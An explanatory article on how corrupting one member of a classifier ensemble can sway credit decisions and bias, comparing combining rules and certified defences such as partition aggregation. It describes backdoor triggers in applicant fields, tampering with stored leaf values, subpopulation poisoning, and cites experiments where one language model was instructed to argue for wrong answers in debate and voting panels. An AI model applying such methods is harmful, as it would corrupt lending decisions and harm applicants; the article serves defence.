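# Attacks on one member of an ensemble of classifiers, and their effect on credit decisions and bias

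## How an ensemble scores an applicant and how a member can be corrupted

An ensemble is a machine-learning system that combines the outputs of several classifiers, called its members, into one decision. The combining rule may be, for instance, a majority vote or an average. A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to sort new cases into classes. In lending, it learns from old loans and whether each was repaid, and estimates how likely a new applicant is to default. A member is corrupted if an attacker controls its outputs, on every application or only on chosen ones, while the other members work as intended.

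Ensembles usually predict better than their members because the members make different mistakes, which partly cancel. That reasoning applies only to accidental errors, not to errors someone has chosen. How far one corrupted member can move the result depends largely on the rule for combining the members' outputs.

### Types of ensemble and why lenders use them

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each member on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and combines their outputs by voting or averaging. A random forest is bagging with decision trees, in which each tree also uses random subsets of the features. Boosting trains its members one after another, each concentrating on what the earlier ones got wrong. In gradient boosting (XGBoost is a popular implementation), each new tree predicts the remaining error, and the ensemble adds up the outputs of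 all the trees. Stacking trains members of different kinds, then trains another model, the combiner, on their outputs. The combiner is often a logistic regression. Voting and averaging, with equal or unequal weights, can also combine models built by separate teams. A cascade runs its members in order, and an early member decides the clear cases alone and passes the rest on.

A "member" can therefore be a single tree among several hundred in a boosted model, or a whole boosted model used alongside a logistic regression and a vendor's score.

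Lenders have a practical reason to combine models: single models have trouble capturing the differences between borrowers and the interactions between financial variables, as *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) explains. Benchmarks mostly favour ensembles. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025), random forests, XGBoost and gradient boosting, all ensembles, performed best. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, describe gradient boosting as often the strongest machine-learning benchmark after decades of comparisons, while linear and logistic models remain the reference for regulators and industry. In their tests of 33 classification methods on 14 loan datasets, a newer kind of model performed best on average.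 These models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, are neural networks that their developers train once on very large numbers of synthetic tables. A lender then supplies its own labelled loans as context and gets predictions with no further training.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than any other type of model. The figure covers every business area, from IT to insurance, so it is weak evidence of how often lenders use gradient boosting.

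### From application to decision

A lender might use an ensemble with five members and average their outputs. The lender extracts features from the applicant's form and credit file, such as income, outstanding debt and the number of missed payments. Each member receives these features and returns a probability of default. If the five probabilities are 3%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 11%, their average is 6%, so the odds of repayment are 0.94 / 0.06, or about 15.7 to 1.

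Lenders usually convert such odds into points:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment), with factor = 20 / ln 2 ≈ 28.85

Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to the logarithm, so it always adds 20 points. The documentation of toad, a software library for building scorecards, gives the formula without fixing the number of points per doubling. The scorecard module of FATE, a platform on which several organisations can train models together, uses 20 points per doubling and an offset of 500 unless the user changes them. With those values the applicant scores 579. If the cut-off is 580, equivalent to odds of 16 to 1 or a default probability of about 5.9%, the lender refuses the loan.

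A majority vote on the same five outputs would have approved the application, since three members put the risk below 5.9%. The average is too high for approval because one member output 11%. If that member had output 10%, the average would have been 5.8%, the score 580 and the decision a loan. A member is pivotal on an application when changing its output alone changes the combined decision. The 11% member is pivotal under averaging but not under the vote, where its switch to approval would only increase the majority from three to four.

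The raw output of a model often needs correcting before it can serve as a probability. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, show the usual procedure on an XGBoost model trained on 117,022 loans. They sorted about 20,000 other loans into 20 bins by raw output, calculated the actual log odds of repayment in each bin, and fitted a curve from raw output to log odds. Then they set the scale so that 650 points meant odds of about 4.7 to 1 and every 30 points doubled the odds. In the formula above, this gives an offset of about 583 and a factor of about 43.3. The choice of curve mattered, since near 650 points the observed odds were 6.6 to 1 with a straight line and 4.3 to 1 with a cubic.

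This scaling offers little protection against a corrupted member. If the member makes everybody look safer by a similar amount, a lender that refits the curve on real outcomes will remove the shift. But Sinay and colleagues point out that the curve has to rise throughout, because it must preserve the model's ranking of applicants. An applicant whom a corrupted member has lifted above others therefore stays above them after scaling.

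### Four routes to a member

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls: the training data, the model itself, its source code, the inputs at prediction time, or only the ability to send queries. Applicants who falsify only their own application control one input. They may overstate their income, or try different answers until a combination passes. This is evasion, the taxonomy's term for an attack on the inputs of a finished model. The false information reaches every member that uses it and may change one decision, but all members keep working as their developers built them. The four routes below go further because each gives the attacker some control over a member's output for other applicants.

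Data poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker can add or alter loan records, or relabel defaulted loans as repaid. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker can control the records but not their labels. This seems more realistic in lending, where the label depends on whether the borrower later repays.

Poisoning the training data rarely corrupts only one member. In bagging, each member trains on n records drawn with replacement from a common pool of n. A member's sample misses any given record with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% for large n, so each poisoned record reaches about 63% of the members. With a few dozen poisoned records, practically every member trains on at least one. Poisoning corrupts a single member only where that member learns from data that the others do not use, as a vendor's model might.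 Unlike a false application, a poisoned record affects other people's applications for as long as the model trained on it stays in service.

A lender may buy an ensemble member from a vendor or download one from a public repository. The supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, can deliver a model with hidden behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as supply-chain poisoning, a category that covers malicious code as well as malicious parameters. In the Dropout Attack, the attacker lowers accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. Pretrained networks such as TabPFN-3 increase this risk because the lender uses the developer's parameters unchanged.

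Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that third parties supply 39% of the AI systems reported by British financial firms, and 53% of those that firms rate as highly material to their business. The overall share was a third in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. An attacker who corrupts a supplied model needs no contact with the lender's data or applicants, and the same model can be part of the ensembles of several lenders.

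Someone with write access to the file or server can tamper with a member's stored parameters after training, for example by altering the values at the ends of a tree's branches or the weights of a network. The training data hold no trace of the change, and the lender's earlier validation tests were run on the unaltered model. Boosting gives no special protection, because its later trees correct the errors of earlier ones only during training. The TrojNN attack, which the taxonomy also describes, starts from a finished network, finds an input pattern that the network already reacts to strongly, and retrains the network to produce the attacker's chosen output when that pattern appears.

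**Control of one partner's inputs.** In federated learning several parties train a model together while each keeps its own data. In the horizontal form they hold the same features for different people, such as several banks with their own customers. In the vertical form they hold different features of the same people. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, give the example of a bank and a financial technology company that jointly predict whether a resident's credit score is high or low. In one common design each partner runs a local model on its own features and sends the result to a coordinator, whose model turns the two results into a prediction:

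L_C = f_C(L_A ‖ L_B)

Here L_A and L_B are the partners' outputs, the bars mean that the coordinator places them side by side, and f_C is the coordinator's model. This has the form of an ensemble with a trained combiner, except that the partners train their members jointly. Most real systems have two partners, and four is the maximum, so each member has a large effect on the result.

A dishonest partner can leave its local model untouched and feed it false features. Pang and colleagues call a set of features an adversarial dominating input if the joint output barely changes whatever the other partners contribute. Formally, the variance of the output over the others' ordinary inputs must stay below a small number ε. They contrast this with an ordinary adversarial example, which is altered just enough to cause an error when combined with one particular record at the bank. If that record changes,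 the joint prediction returns to normal. Similarly, an applicant's bank record can outweigh a lie on an application form, but it has little effect against a dominating input.

In horizontal federated learning, by contrast, every participant receives a copy of the complete model and makes its own predictions, so a dishonest participant cannot interfere when a decision is made. It can, however, send malicious updates during training that corrupt the shared model. Because the participants all contribute to a single classifier, an attack by one of them is similar to corrupting one member of an ensemble, but not the same.

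### What the attacker may want

An attacker may want a favourable score for chosen people, who could be accomplices or paying customers, without changing anything else about the system, since a visible change invites an investigation. Two kinds of attack in the taxonomy fit this aim. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for a few cases picked in advance, and a backdoor changes it for anybody who knows the right pattern.

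A cruder attack aims for general damage, making the model so inaccurate that the lender loses money or has to withdraw it. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks can usually be detected from standard performance measures because performance drops so much.

Bias against a group lies between these. The closest category in the taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker picks out a group by a few shared features and, in tabular data, flips the labels of matching records. The attack also affects members of the group who never appeared in the training data. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and needs fewer poisoned records to harm a smaller group.

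### Measuring a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The first published version, BadNets in 2017, used a small patch in the corner of an image. In a loan application, the trigger could be an unusual combination of otherwise ordinary values. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor poisoning requires control over the training data and, later, over the input. In lending, controlling the input is easy if the trigger lies in fields that applicants fill in themselves. This looks like a person adjusting their own application, but it works only because somebody corrupted a member of the ensemble beforehand.

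One of the two numbers researchers report is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the output the attacker wants. If 950 of 1,000 applications with the trigger are approved, the rate is 95%. The rate is informative only for applicants whom an uncorrupted model would refuse. If that model would approve 60% of the applications anyway, a trigger with no effect would still have a success rate of 60%.

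Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger, and an attacker wants to keep it unchanged. When few borrowers default, a corrupted model can do quite poorly at spotting defaulters while its accuracy hardly changes. In Give Me Some Credit, one of the public data sets that Baesens and colleagues use, 6.7% of the 150,000 borrowers default, so a model that approves everyone is right 93.3% of the time.

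### Measuring bias

The common fairness measures compare approvals between groups. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 720 (90%) | 420 (70%) |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Approved among those who would default | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 760 (76%) | 500 (50%) |

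The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, here 76% − 50% = 26 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 50 / 76, or about 0.66. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The equalized odds gap compares only people with the same true outcome. It is 20 points among those who would repay and zero among those who would default. A study that reports a single number may use the larger of these two gaps (20 points here) or their average (10 points).

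One of these measures can be zero when the other is not. If the lender approved 90% of group B's good borrowers as well, the equalized odds gap would disappear, but group B's total approval rate would still be only 62%, leaving a demographic parity gap of 14 points. So 14 of the 26 points in the table come from the groups' different repayment rates, and 12 come from the lender approving good borrowers at different rates in each group. An attack meant to increase bias can increase either part.

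Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack. Refusing another 120 good borrowers in group B lowers accuracy by 6 points when the two groups are equally large. If group B makes up only 5% of applicants, refusing the same share of the group lowers it by 0.6 points.

A lender that knows which group each applicant belongs to can compute the demographic parity gap and the disparate impact ratio from its decisions alone. The equalized odds gap also depends on whether the people it refused would have repaid, which the lender never observes. Credit modellers call estimating these missing outcomes reject inference, and Baesens and colleagues list it among the standing difficulties of predicting default. Researchers who run experiments on data sets with a known outcome for every record can report equalized odds gaps that a working lender could only estimate.

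## What one corrupted member can change, by combining rule

The effect of one extreme output depends on the combining rule and on what the other members output for the same applicant. Most of the results below follow arithmetically from the definition of each rule, assuming an attacker who fully controls one member and has no control over the others. Two of the experiments cited here corrupted a member, but they used language models answering questions, not credit models.

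### Majority votes

In a majority vote among an odd number of members, a member is pivotal only where the others split evenly. For every other applicant the outcome stays the same whatever that member outputs. If each of n members is right with probability p and they err independently, the others split evenly with probability

P(pivotal) = C(n − 1, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)ᵐ, where m = (n − 1)/2

and C(n − 1, m) is the number of ways to pick m members out of n − 1. For three members that are each 80% accurate, this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

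Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, work out the damage for this case. Without an attack the vote is right when at least two members are right, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If one member is always wrong, the other two must both be right, and accuracy drops to 0.8² = 0.64. In larger ensembles, (n + 1)/2 of the remaining n − 1 members must be right. (The paper's general formula starts its sum one member too low, but its three-member result is correct.)

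| Members | Accuracy, none corrupted | Accuracy, one always wrong | One member is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 96.7% | 2.6% |

The loss in each row is p × P(pivotal), because corruption lowers accuracy only where the member is pivotal and would otherwise have been right. The attacked ensemble is less accurate than a single uncorrupted member when it has three members, and slightly more accurate when it has five.

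The same calculation applies to an attacker who wants loans approved for people likely to default. If each member correctly refuses 80% of these applicants, an uncorrupted ensemble of five approves 5.8% of them. If one member has a backdoor that makes it approve every application with the trigger, the ensemble approves 18.1% of the triggered applications. A backdoor that always works on its own member therefore has an attack success rate of only 18% against the ensemble. With three members the rate would be 36%, and with eleven about 3%.

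These figures are averages over applicants of equal difficulty, but an attacker can choose which applicants to target. One member of five is pivotal 37.5% of the time when each member has only a 50% chance of being right, and 1.4% of the time when each has a 95% chance. A corrupted member is therefore most useful for borderline applicants, and nearly useless for someone whom all the other members would clearly refuse.

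The damage also depends on which member the attacker corrupts. Amayuelas and colleagues consider three members with accuracies of 75%, 80% and 85%, whose vote is right 89.75% of the time. Accuracy drops to 60% if the best member is always wrong, and to 68% if the worst one is.

*Designing Stable Elections*, a survey from 2020, includes a proof that among "balanced" voting rules, majority voting has the fewest combinations of votes in which an adversary can alter the result. A rule is balanced if each of two outcomes wins in half of all possible combinations. With five voters there are 32 combinations, and changing one vote can alter a majority result in the 20 that split three to two. If one voter decides alone, changing that vote alters the result in all 32. The proof lets the adversary pick which vote to change, a sensible assumption for a lender that does not know which member is corrupted.

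A lender could also favor refusals by requiring four approvals out of five, which would make it harder for an attacker to obtain loans but easier to block them. The corrupted member would get only 2.7% of the bad applicants approved, since at least three of the other four members would have to make a mistake. But even without an attack, the share of good applicants who get a loan would drop from 94.2% to 73.7%, and a corrupted member that always refuses would cut it to 41%.

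### Weighted votes

Many ensembles give some members more weight than others. If member i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is +1 when it votes to approve and −1 when it votes to refuse, then member j is pivotal when

wⱼ > | Σ wᵢsᵢ |, summed over all members except j

The corrupted member can decide the outcome only if its weight exceeds the net margin among the other members. A member with more than half of the total weight always meets this condition, so the others have no influence.

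Even when no member holds more than half the weight, unequal weights give some members much more influence than others. In an ensemble of five independent members, each 80% accurate, with weights of 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8%, the heaviest member's vote can change the decision on 37% of applications and the lightest's on 5%. Under equal weights, the figure is 15% for every member. If the heaviest member is always wrong, the ensemble's accuracy falls to 61%.

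Lenders have good reason to give the most weight to the member that performs best in validation. A backdoor leaves accuracy on clean data nearly unchanged, so a corrupted member gets as much weight as an uncorrupted one of the same quality. An attacker who can choose which member to corrupt would choose the one with the most weight.

### Averages and medians

Voting discards each member's confidence. Most credit ensembles combine probabilities instead, so the size of a false output matters as well as its direction.

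Suppose a lender grants loans when the combined probability of default is below 0.20. With 20 points per doubling of the odds and an offset of 500, that cut-off equals 540 points. For one applicant, the five members output 0.20, 0.24, 0.21, 0.23 and 0.22. The average is 0.22, or about 537 points, so the lender refuses the loan. If an attacker makes the last member output 0, the average falls to 0.88 / 5 = 0.176, the score rises by 8 points to about 545, and the lender grants the loan.

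Under a majority vote, the lender would still refuse, by four votes to one. It would also refuse if it used the median, the middle value of the sorted outputs. The attack moves the median only from 0.22 to 0.21, which is equivalent to less than 2 points. Whatever the last member outputs, the median must lie between the second and third of the other four values, 0.21 and 0.23.

With an odd number of members, the median probability is below the cut-off exactly when more than half of the members' probabilities are. If every member votes using that same cut-off, the median and the majority vote therefore always produce the same decision, and the accuracy figures for voting apply to the median too. Unlike a vote, the median gives the lender a probability it can use to set the interest rate.

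If the ensemble averages its members' outputs, changing one output from p to p′ changes the average of n members by (p′ − p)/n. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one member can shift the average by at most 1/n, which is 0.20 for the five members here. An attacker who wants a loan granted can lower the average by only 0.044, because the member's output was 0.22 and cannot fall below 0. The attack works only for applicants whose average output from the other four members is below 0.25.

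An attacker who wants applicants refused can do far more. If one member of five outputs 1, the average is at least 0.20 even when all the others output 0, so that member can make this lender refuse every applicant. With the stricter cut-off from the previous section, a default probability of about 5.9%, one corrupted member could do this in an ensemble of up to 16. One member can shift the average by at most 1/n, but lenders set their cut-offs low on the probability scale, so a shift of that size can decide every application. Averaging is therefore a weak safeguard against an attack that aims to deny loans to a particular group.

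The largest possible shift also depends on what counts as a member. In a random forest that averages the outputs of 500 trees, one tampered tree can shift the result by at most 0.002. If the lender then averages the forest's output with those of four other models, tampering with the whole forest can shift the final result by up to 0.20.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move a result without limit. For the mean of n outputs it is 1/n, because one sufficiently extreme value is enough. For the median it approaches one half as n grows, and with five members an attacker must corrupt three. Strictly, the mean's breakdown point applies only to unbounded outputs, so it does not apply to averaged probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1.

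Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) warned in *On Combining Classifiers* that one outlying output can shift the average enough to cause a wrong decision, and suggested the median as a robust alternative. Yet in their experiments the sum rule, which is equivalent to averaging when the classes are equally likely beforehand, performed best of the rules compared. Their analysis attributes this to its low sensitivity to estimation errors. This result is compatible with the warning because those errors were accidental and came from classifiers that all worked as intended. Averaging works well with many slightly wrong outputs because it uses all of them, so it also gives weight to a deliberately false one.

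The same paper covers rules that take the highest or the lowest of the members' probabilities. A cautious lender that used the highest default probability would still see 0.24 for this applicant and refuse. The corrupted member could have any applicant refused but could not get one approved. If the lender used the lowest probability, the reverse would hold.

### Averages of log-odds

Some systems average log-odds instead of probabilities:

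combined log-odds = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

This change has little effect on ordinary outputs. The applicant's five uncorrupted outputs give a combined probability of 0.22 by either method. But log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no lower limit. Suppose the last member outputs log-odds of −12, equivalent to a default probability of about 0.000006. The sum is then −17.07 and the average −3.41, which converts to a combined probability of about 0.03. The score rises by 62 points, to 599.

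| Combining rule | Before | After | Change in score | Decision after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 of 5 refuse | 4 of 5 refuse | none | refusal |
| Median | 0.22 | 0.21 | +2 | refusal |
| Average of probabilities | 0.22 | 0.176 | +8 | loan |
| Average of log-odds | 0.22 | 0.03 | +62 | loan |

Outputs of 0.000006 and 0.001 are practically the same on the probability scale but 5.1 units apart on the log-odds scale. With five members, each further unit adds almost 6 points to the applicant's score, so the attacker can produce any score by making the corrupted member's output extreme enough.

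There are good reasons to combine forecasts this way. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes it as averaging the evidence behind the experts' forecasts, and notes that the result behaves much more like a geometric mean than an arithmetic one. For example, averaging the log-odds of 0.001 and 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.03, while the ordinary average is 0.25. If the first expert has strong evidence, 0.03 may be the better forecast. But *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that plain averaging often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit.

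*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) says that averaging probabilities is right when one of several alternative cases applies and nobody knows which. Multiplying odds, with a correction for the prior, is right when the sources start from the same prior probability and have independent evidence. Multiplying odds means adding log-odds without dividing by n, so for the applicant above, the corrupted member would move the score by about 310 points instead of 62. The paper also mentions a technique from forecasting tournaments that multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1 to make the combined forecast more decisive. This improved forecasters' results, but it would multiply an attacker's shift by the same factor.

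In the extreme case, one member can veto an outcome. If it assigns probability zero to default, its log-odds are minus infinity and the combined probability is also zero, whatever the others output. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats this as an advantage of the method because every participant can rule out an outcome. It considers the lack of a veto a disadvantage of averaging probabilities. For a lender with a corrupted member, however, the veto is a disadvantage. Kittler and colleagues had already called the closely related product rule severe, since a single classifier can block a class by giving it a probability close to zero.

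The lender can restore a limit by clipping the outputs, for example by raising any below 0.01 to 0.01 before converting them to log-odds. The corrupted member can then contribute no less than −4.6, which puts the combined probability at about 0.13 and raises the score by 19 points. That is a third of the previous shift, but it still takes this applicant, who was 3.5 points short, past the cut-off.

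### Boosted trees

When gradient boosting predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the trees' outputs add up to log-odds, which the model then converts into a probability:

log-odds = starting value + tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree T

A boosted model adds up its trees' outputs without dividing by the number of trees. Normally this is harmless, because most trees make only small corrections. But someone who can edit the stored model can write any number at the end of a branch. Changing one value from 0 to −12 would change the score of every applicant who reaches that branch by 346 points, whether the model has 50 trees or 5,000.

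XGBoost has a setting, max_delta_step, that caps the output of each leaf, the end point of a branch. The default is 0, which means no cap, and according to the documentation users rarely need one. If a lender does set a cap, it limits only the values that training can produce, so somebody could still change the stored values afterwards.

An attacker could use a less conspicuous number. Lowering an applicant's default probability from 0.22 to just under 0.20 takes a change of about 0.12 in log-odds, which could pass for an ordinary leaf value. In a random forest of 500 trees, even the largest possible change to one tree would move this applicant's score by only about a third of a point. Both models have hundreds of trees, so the difference comes only from how they combine them.

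This comparison does not apply to data poisoning, which affects many trees at once.

### Trained combiners

When the combiner in a stacked ensemble is a logistic regression, it computes

log-odds = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ

where zᵢ is the output of member i and the coefficients b come from training. When the members output probabilities, member i can shift the result by at most the size of its coefficient. With a coefficient of 4, reducing an output from 0.22 to 0 lowers the log-odds of default by 0.88, or about 25 points. When the members output log-odds, there is no limit. In both cases the coefficients reflect how useful each member was during training, so a member that performed well then, and that an attacker corrupts later, keeps its influence.

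No simple formula gives one member's influence on a more flexible combiner. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested an extreme case, in which a language model reads the other members' answers and writes the final one. Three models answered first, three more revised those answers, and a seventh combined them. The researchers corrupted one of the seven by instructing it to argue for wrong conclusions.

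On a benchmark of open questions, the system's win rate against a fixed competitor fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, which eliminated the gain from using several models. The worst result was on a multiple-choice reading test, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the combining model could not see the text and had to rely on the other models, each of which had only part of it. The corrupted model was also in the second layer and ignored what the first layer had written. Without help, the combining model scored 37.9% on this test. Larger combining models resisted better, but their accuracy also dropped significantly.

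All the formulas in this section assume that the attacker changes only one output. This assumption does not hold for language models that discuss their answers. Amayuelas and colleagues had three copies of a model debate for three rounds and then vote, with one copy instructed to defend a wrong answer. With Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the accuracy of the two uncorrupted copies fell from 48.5% in the first round to 33.5% in the third, and the accuracy of the vote fell from 37.0% to 24.8%. With GPT-4o on the same test, the accuracy of the vote rose slightly, from 57.4% to 60.0%. Conventional credit models do not use each other's outputs, so one corrupted model cannot influence the others this way unless a lender adds components that do use them.

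### Cascades

In a cascade, one member decides each application, and the others cannot outvote it. If the first member normally decides 60% of applications, an attacker who controls it controls those decisions, and can take over the remaining 40% by raising its reported confidence so that it never passes an application on. A corrupted second member can affect only the applications that the first one passes on. Lenders can reduce the danger by restricting the first member, for example by allowing it only to refuse applications or pass them on. An attacker who corrupts it can then block loans but cannot use it to grant them.

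Cascades also have a weakness that requires no corrupted member. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades of neural networks that classify images. Each member outputs a class and, when it can, a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the image smaller than a distance ε would alter that member's answer. The first member with a certificate decides, and its certificate counts for the whole cascade. If no member has one, the last member decides.

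Mangal and colleagues prove that the cascade's certificate can be false even when all the members' certificates are true. Two members are enough for a counterexample. For image x, the first member has no certificate, so the second decides, with a certificate for class A. For another image, x′, which is very close to x, the first member has a certificate for class B, so it decides, and the cascade's answer changes from A to B. Both members' certificates are still true, but the small change to the image changed which member decided.

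The researchers then built an attack that searches for such images, and tried it on published cascades of two to seven networks. In the worst case, on handwritten digits, the cascade gave the right answer and issued a certificate for 96% of the test images. The attack found a successful alteration for 89% of those, leaving the cascade correct and unbroken on 11% of the test set. The best single member was correct, with a valid certificate, on 96%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack broke only 3% to 18% of the certified answers. The experiment altered only the input, and small changes to pixels are only loosely comparable to changes in a loan application. But the proof holds for any cascade of this kind, and it shows that a cascade can lose a protection that each of its members has.

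The same paper offers weighted voting as a sound alternative. Its condition, which resembles the one for pivotality, is that the certified votes for the winning class must outweigh all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other class. The winning class would then still win even if every uncertified member switched to the strongest other class. Certificates against corrupted members, covered in the next section, use similar counting.

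### When members make the same mistakes

The accuracy figures for voting assumed that members err independently. Real members learn from similar data and tend to find the same cases hard.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of language models departs from independence. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. No model was corrupted. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

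effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent models with the same individual error rates. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Using only one model per developer did not help, and more sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to independence. Two further sets of language tasks gave between 2.3 and 2.5 effective votes.

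Other recent studies of language models found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-member jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. None of these studies tested credit models. Members that a lender trains on the same loans, with the same features, should be at least as likely to make the same mistakes, though the correlation between their errors will vary by lender.

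Correlation between members' errors changes what a corrupted member can do. Suppose five members are each 80% accurate. On 40% of applications they are all right or all wrong together, and on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two members' errors is then 0.4, close to Kohli's figure.

| Five members, each 80% accurate | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
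| One member is pivotal | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Accuracy, none corrupted | 94.2% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, one always wrong | 81.9% | 81.2% |

Correlation makes the corrupted member pivotal less often, because members that agree with each other outvote it. The attack therefore lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 12. But the attacked ensembles end up almost equally accurate, because correlation has already removed much of the benefit of combining models. With perfect correlation, one corrupted member of five could never change the decision, and the ensemble would be no better than a single model.

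In the first round of the debate experiment, before the models had seen each other's answers, the two uncorrupted copies of Llama 3 were right on 49.4% and 47.6% of the TruthfulQA questions. If they had erred independently, both would have been right on 23.5%, and Amayuelas and colleagues' voting formula would predict the same accuracy for the vote. The vote was actually right on 37.0%. This is probably because two copies of one model tend to answer the same questions correctly, although the handling of three-way ties may explain part of the difference.

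Diversity can therefore increase the power of a corrupted member. A hypothetical example from Mangal and colleagues shows this, although they use it to show the benefits of voting. Each of three members has a correct, certified answer on 50 of 100 inputs, and these overlap so that exactly two members cover each of the first 75. A vote then has correct, certified answers on all 75, but each answer has only the two votes it needs. If one member is corrupted, the vote keeps correct, certified answers only on the 25 inputs that the other two both cover.

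Adding members helps only up to a point. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that with a correlation of 0.1 between votes, the vote of even a thousand members is no more concentrated than that of about ten independent ones. It also proves that when a shared cause makes the average member more likely wrong than right on some cases, a majority vote will get those cases wrong however many members it has. The effect of size on an attack against one member is less clear-cut, because that member's share of the vote does keep shrinking as others are added. An attacker would find it hard to sway a thousand correlated members by corrupting one, but could easily mislead them through a flaw they all share.

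Such a flaw may affect only some applicants. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes panels whose members fail together everywhere from panels whose members fail together on a vulnerable subgroup. In lending, that subgroup might be recent immigrants or young people, whose credit files contain little information. The average correlation between members could be low across all applicants even when the members give the same wrong answer for these people. An attacker who finds such a flaw can exploit it using only the application form, and one who can poison the members' shared training data can create it.

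## What can be proved about protection, and what inspection cannot find

A lender rarely knows whether any classifier in its ensemble is corrupted, let alone which one. For some decisions, it can still prove that the outcome would stay the same however an attacker corrupted up to a stated number of classifiers or training records. Such a proof is called a certificate. The main method for obtaining certificates, partition aggregation, protects against data poisoning, which can affect nearly every member of an ordinary ensemble at once. A certificate does not reveal whether a particular classifier is corrupted, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

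### Partition aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one member on each part and takes a majority vote. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns a record's contents into a number, assigns each record to a part, so each record influences exactly one member.

The part to which a record is assigned must depend only on the record itself. If a lender put its first 4,000 loans in one part, the next 4,000 in another, and so on, inserting one false loan at the top of the file would push a record across every boundary and alter every part. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part and fix the random seed. Otherwise a member might vote differently after being retrained on the same data.

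The certificate comes from counting votes. An attacker who corrupts one member can at most take a vote from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, which closes the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result survives m corrupted members as long as n₁ − m is still greater than n₂ + m. The number of corrupted members that the vote tolerates is therefore

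certificate = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

If the gap is even and ties go to the runner-up, the certificate is one lower. With two classes and an odd number of members, ties cannot occur.

| Vote | Gap | Corrupted members tolerated | Worst result with that many corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 8 | 9 | 4 | 13 to 12 |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 to 2 |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 to 2 |

A fifth corrupted member would turn the first vote into 12 to 13. The 3 to 2 vote cannot withstand even one corrupted member, because changing any of the three majority votes would reverse the result.

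The argument so far is about corrupted members, and it holds however the attacker corrupted them. It extends to training records if they are partitioned and each member is trained on a different part. Adding or deleting a record then changes only one part, so four added records can corrupt at most four members, too few to overturn a 17 to 8 vote. Editing a record counts as two changes, because the edited version may go to a different part, so the same vote is guaranteed to withstand only two edited records. These limits are conservative, because several poisoned records may fall in the same part and corrupt only one member.

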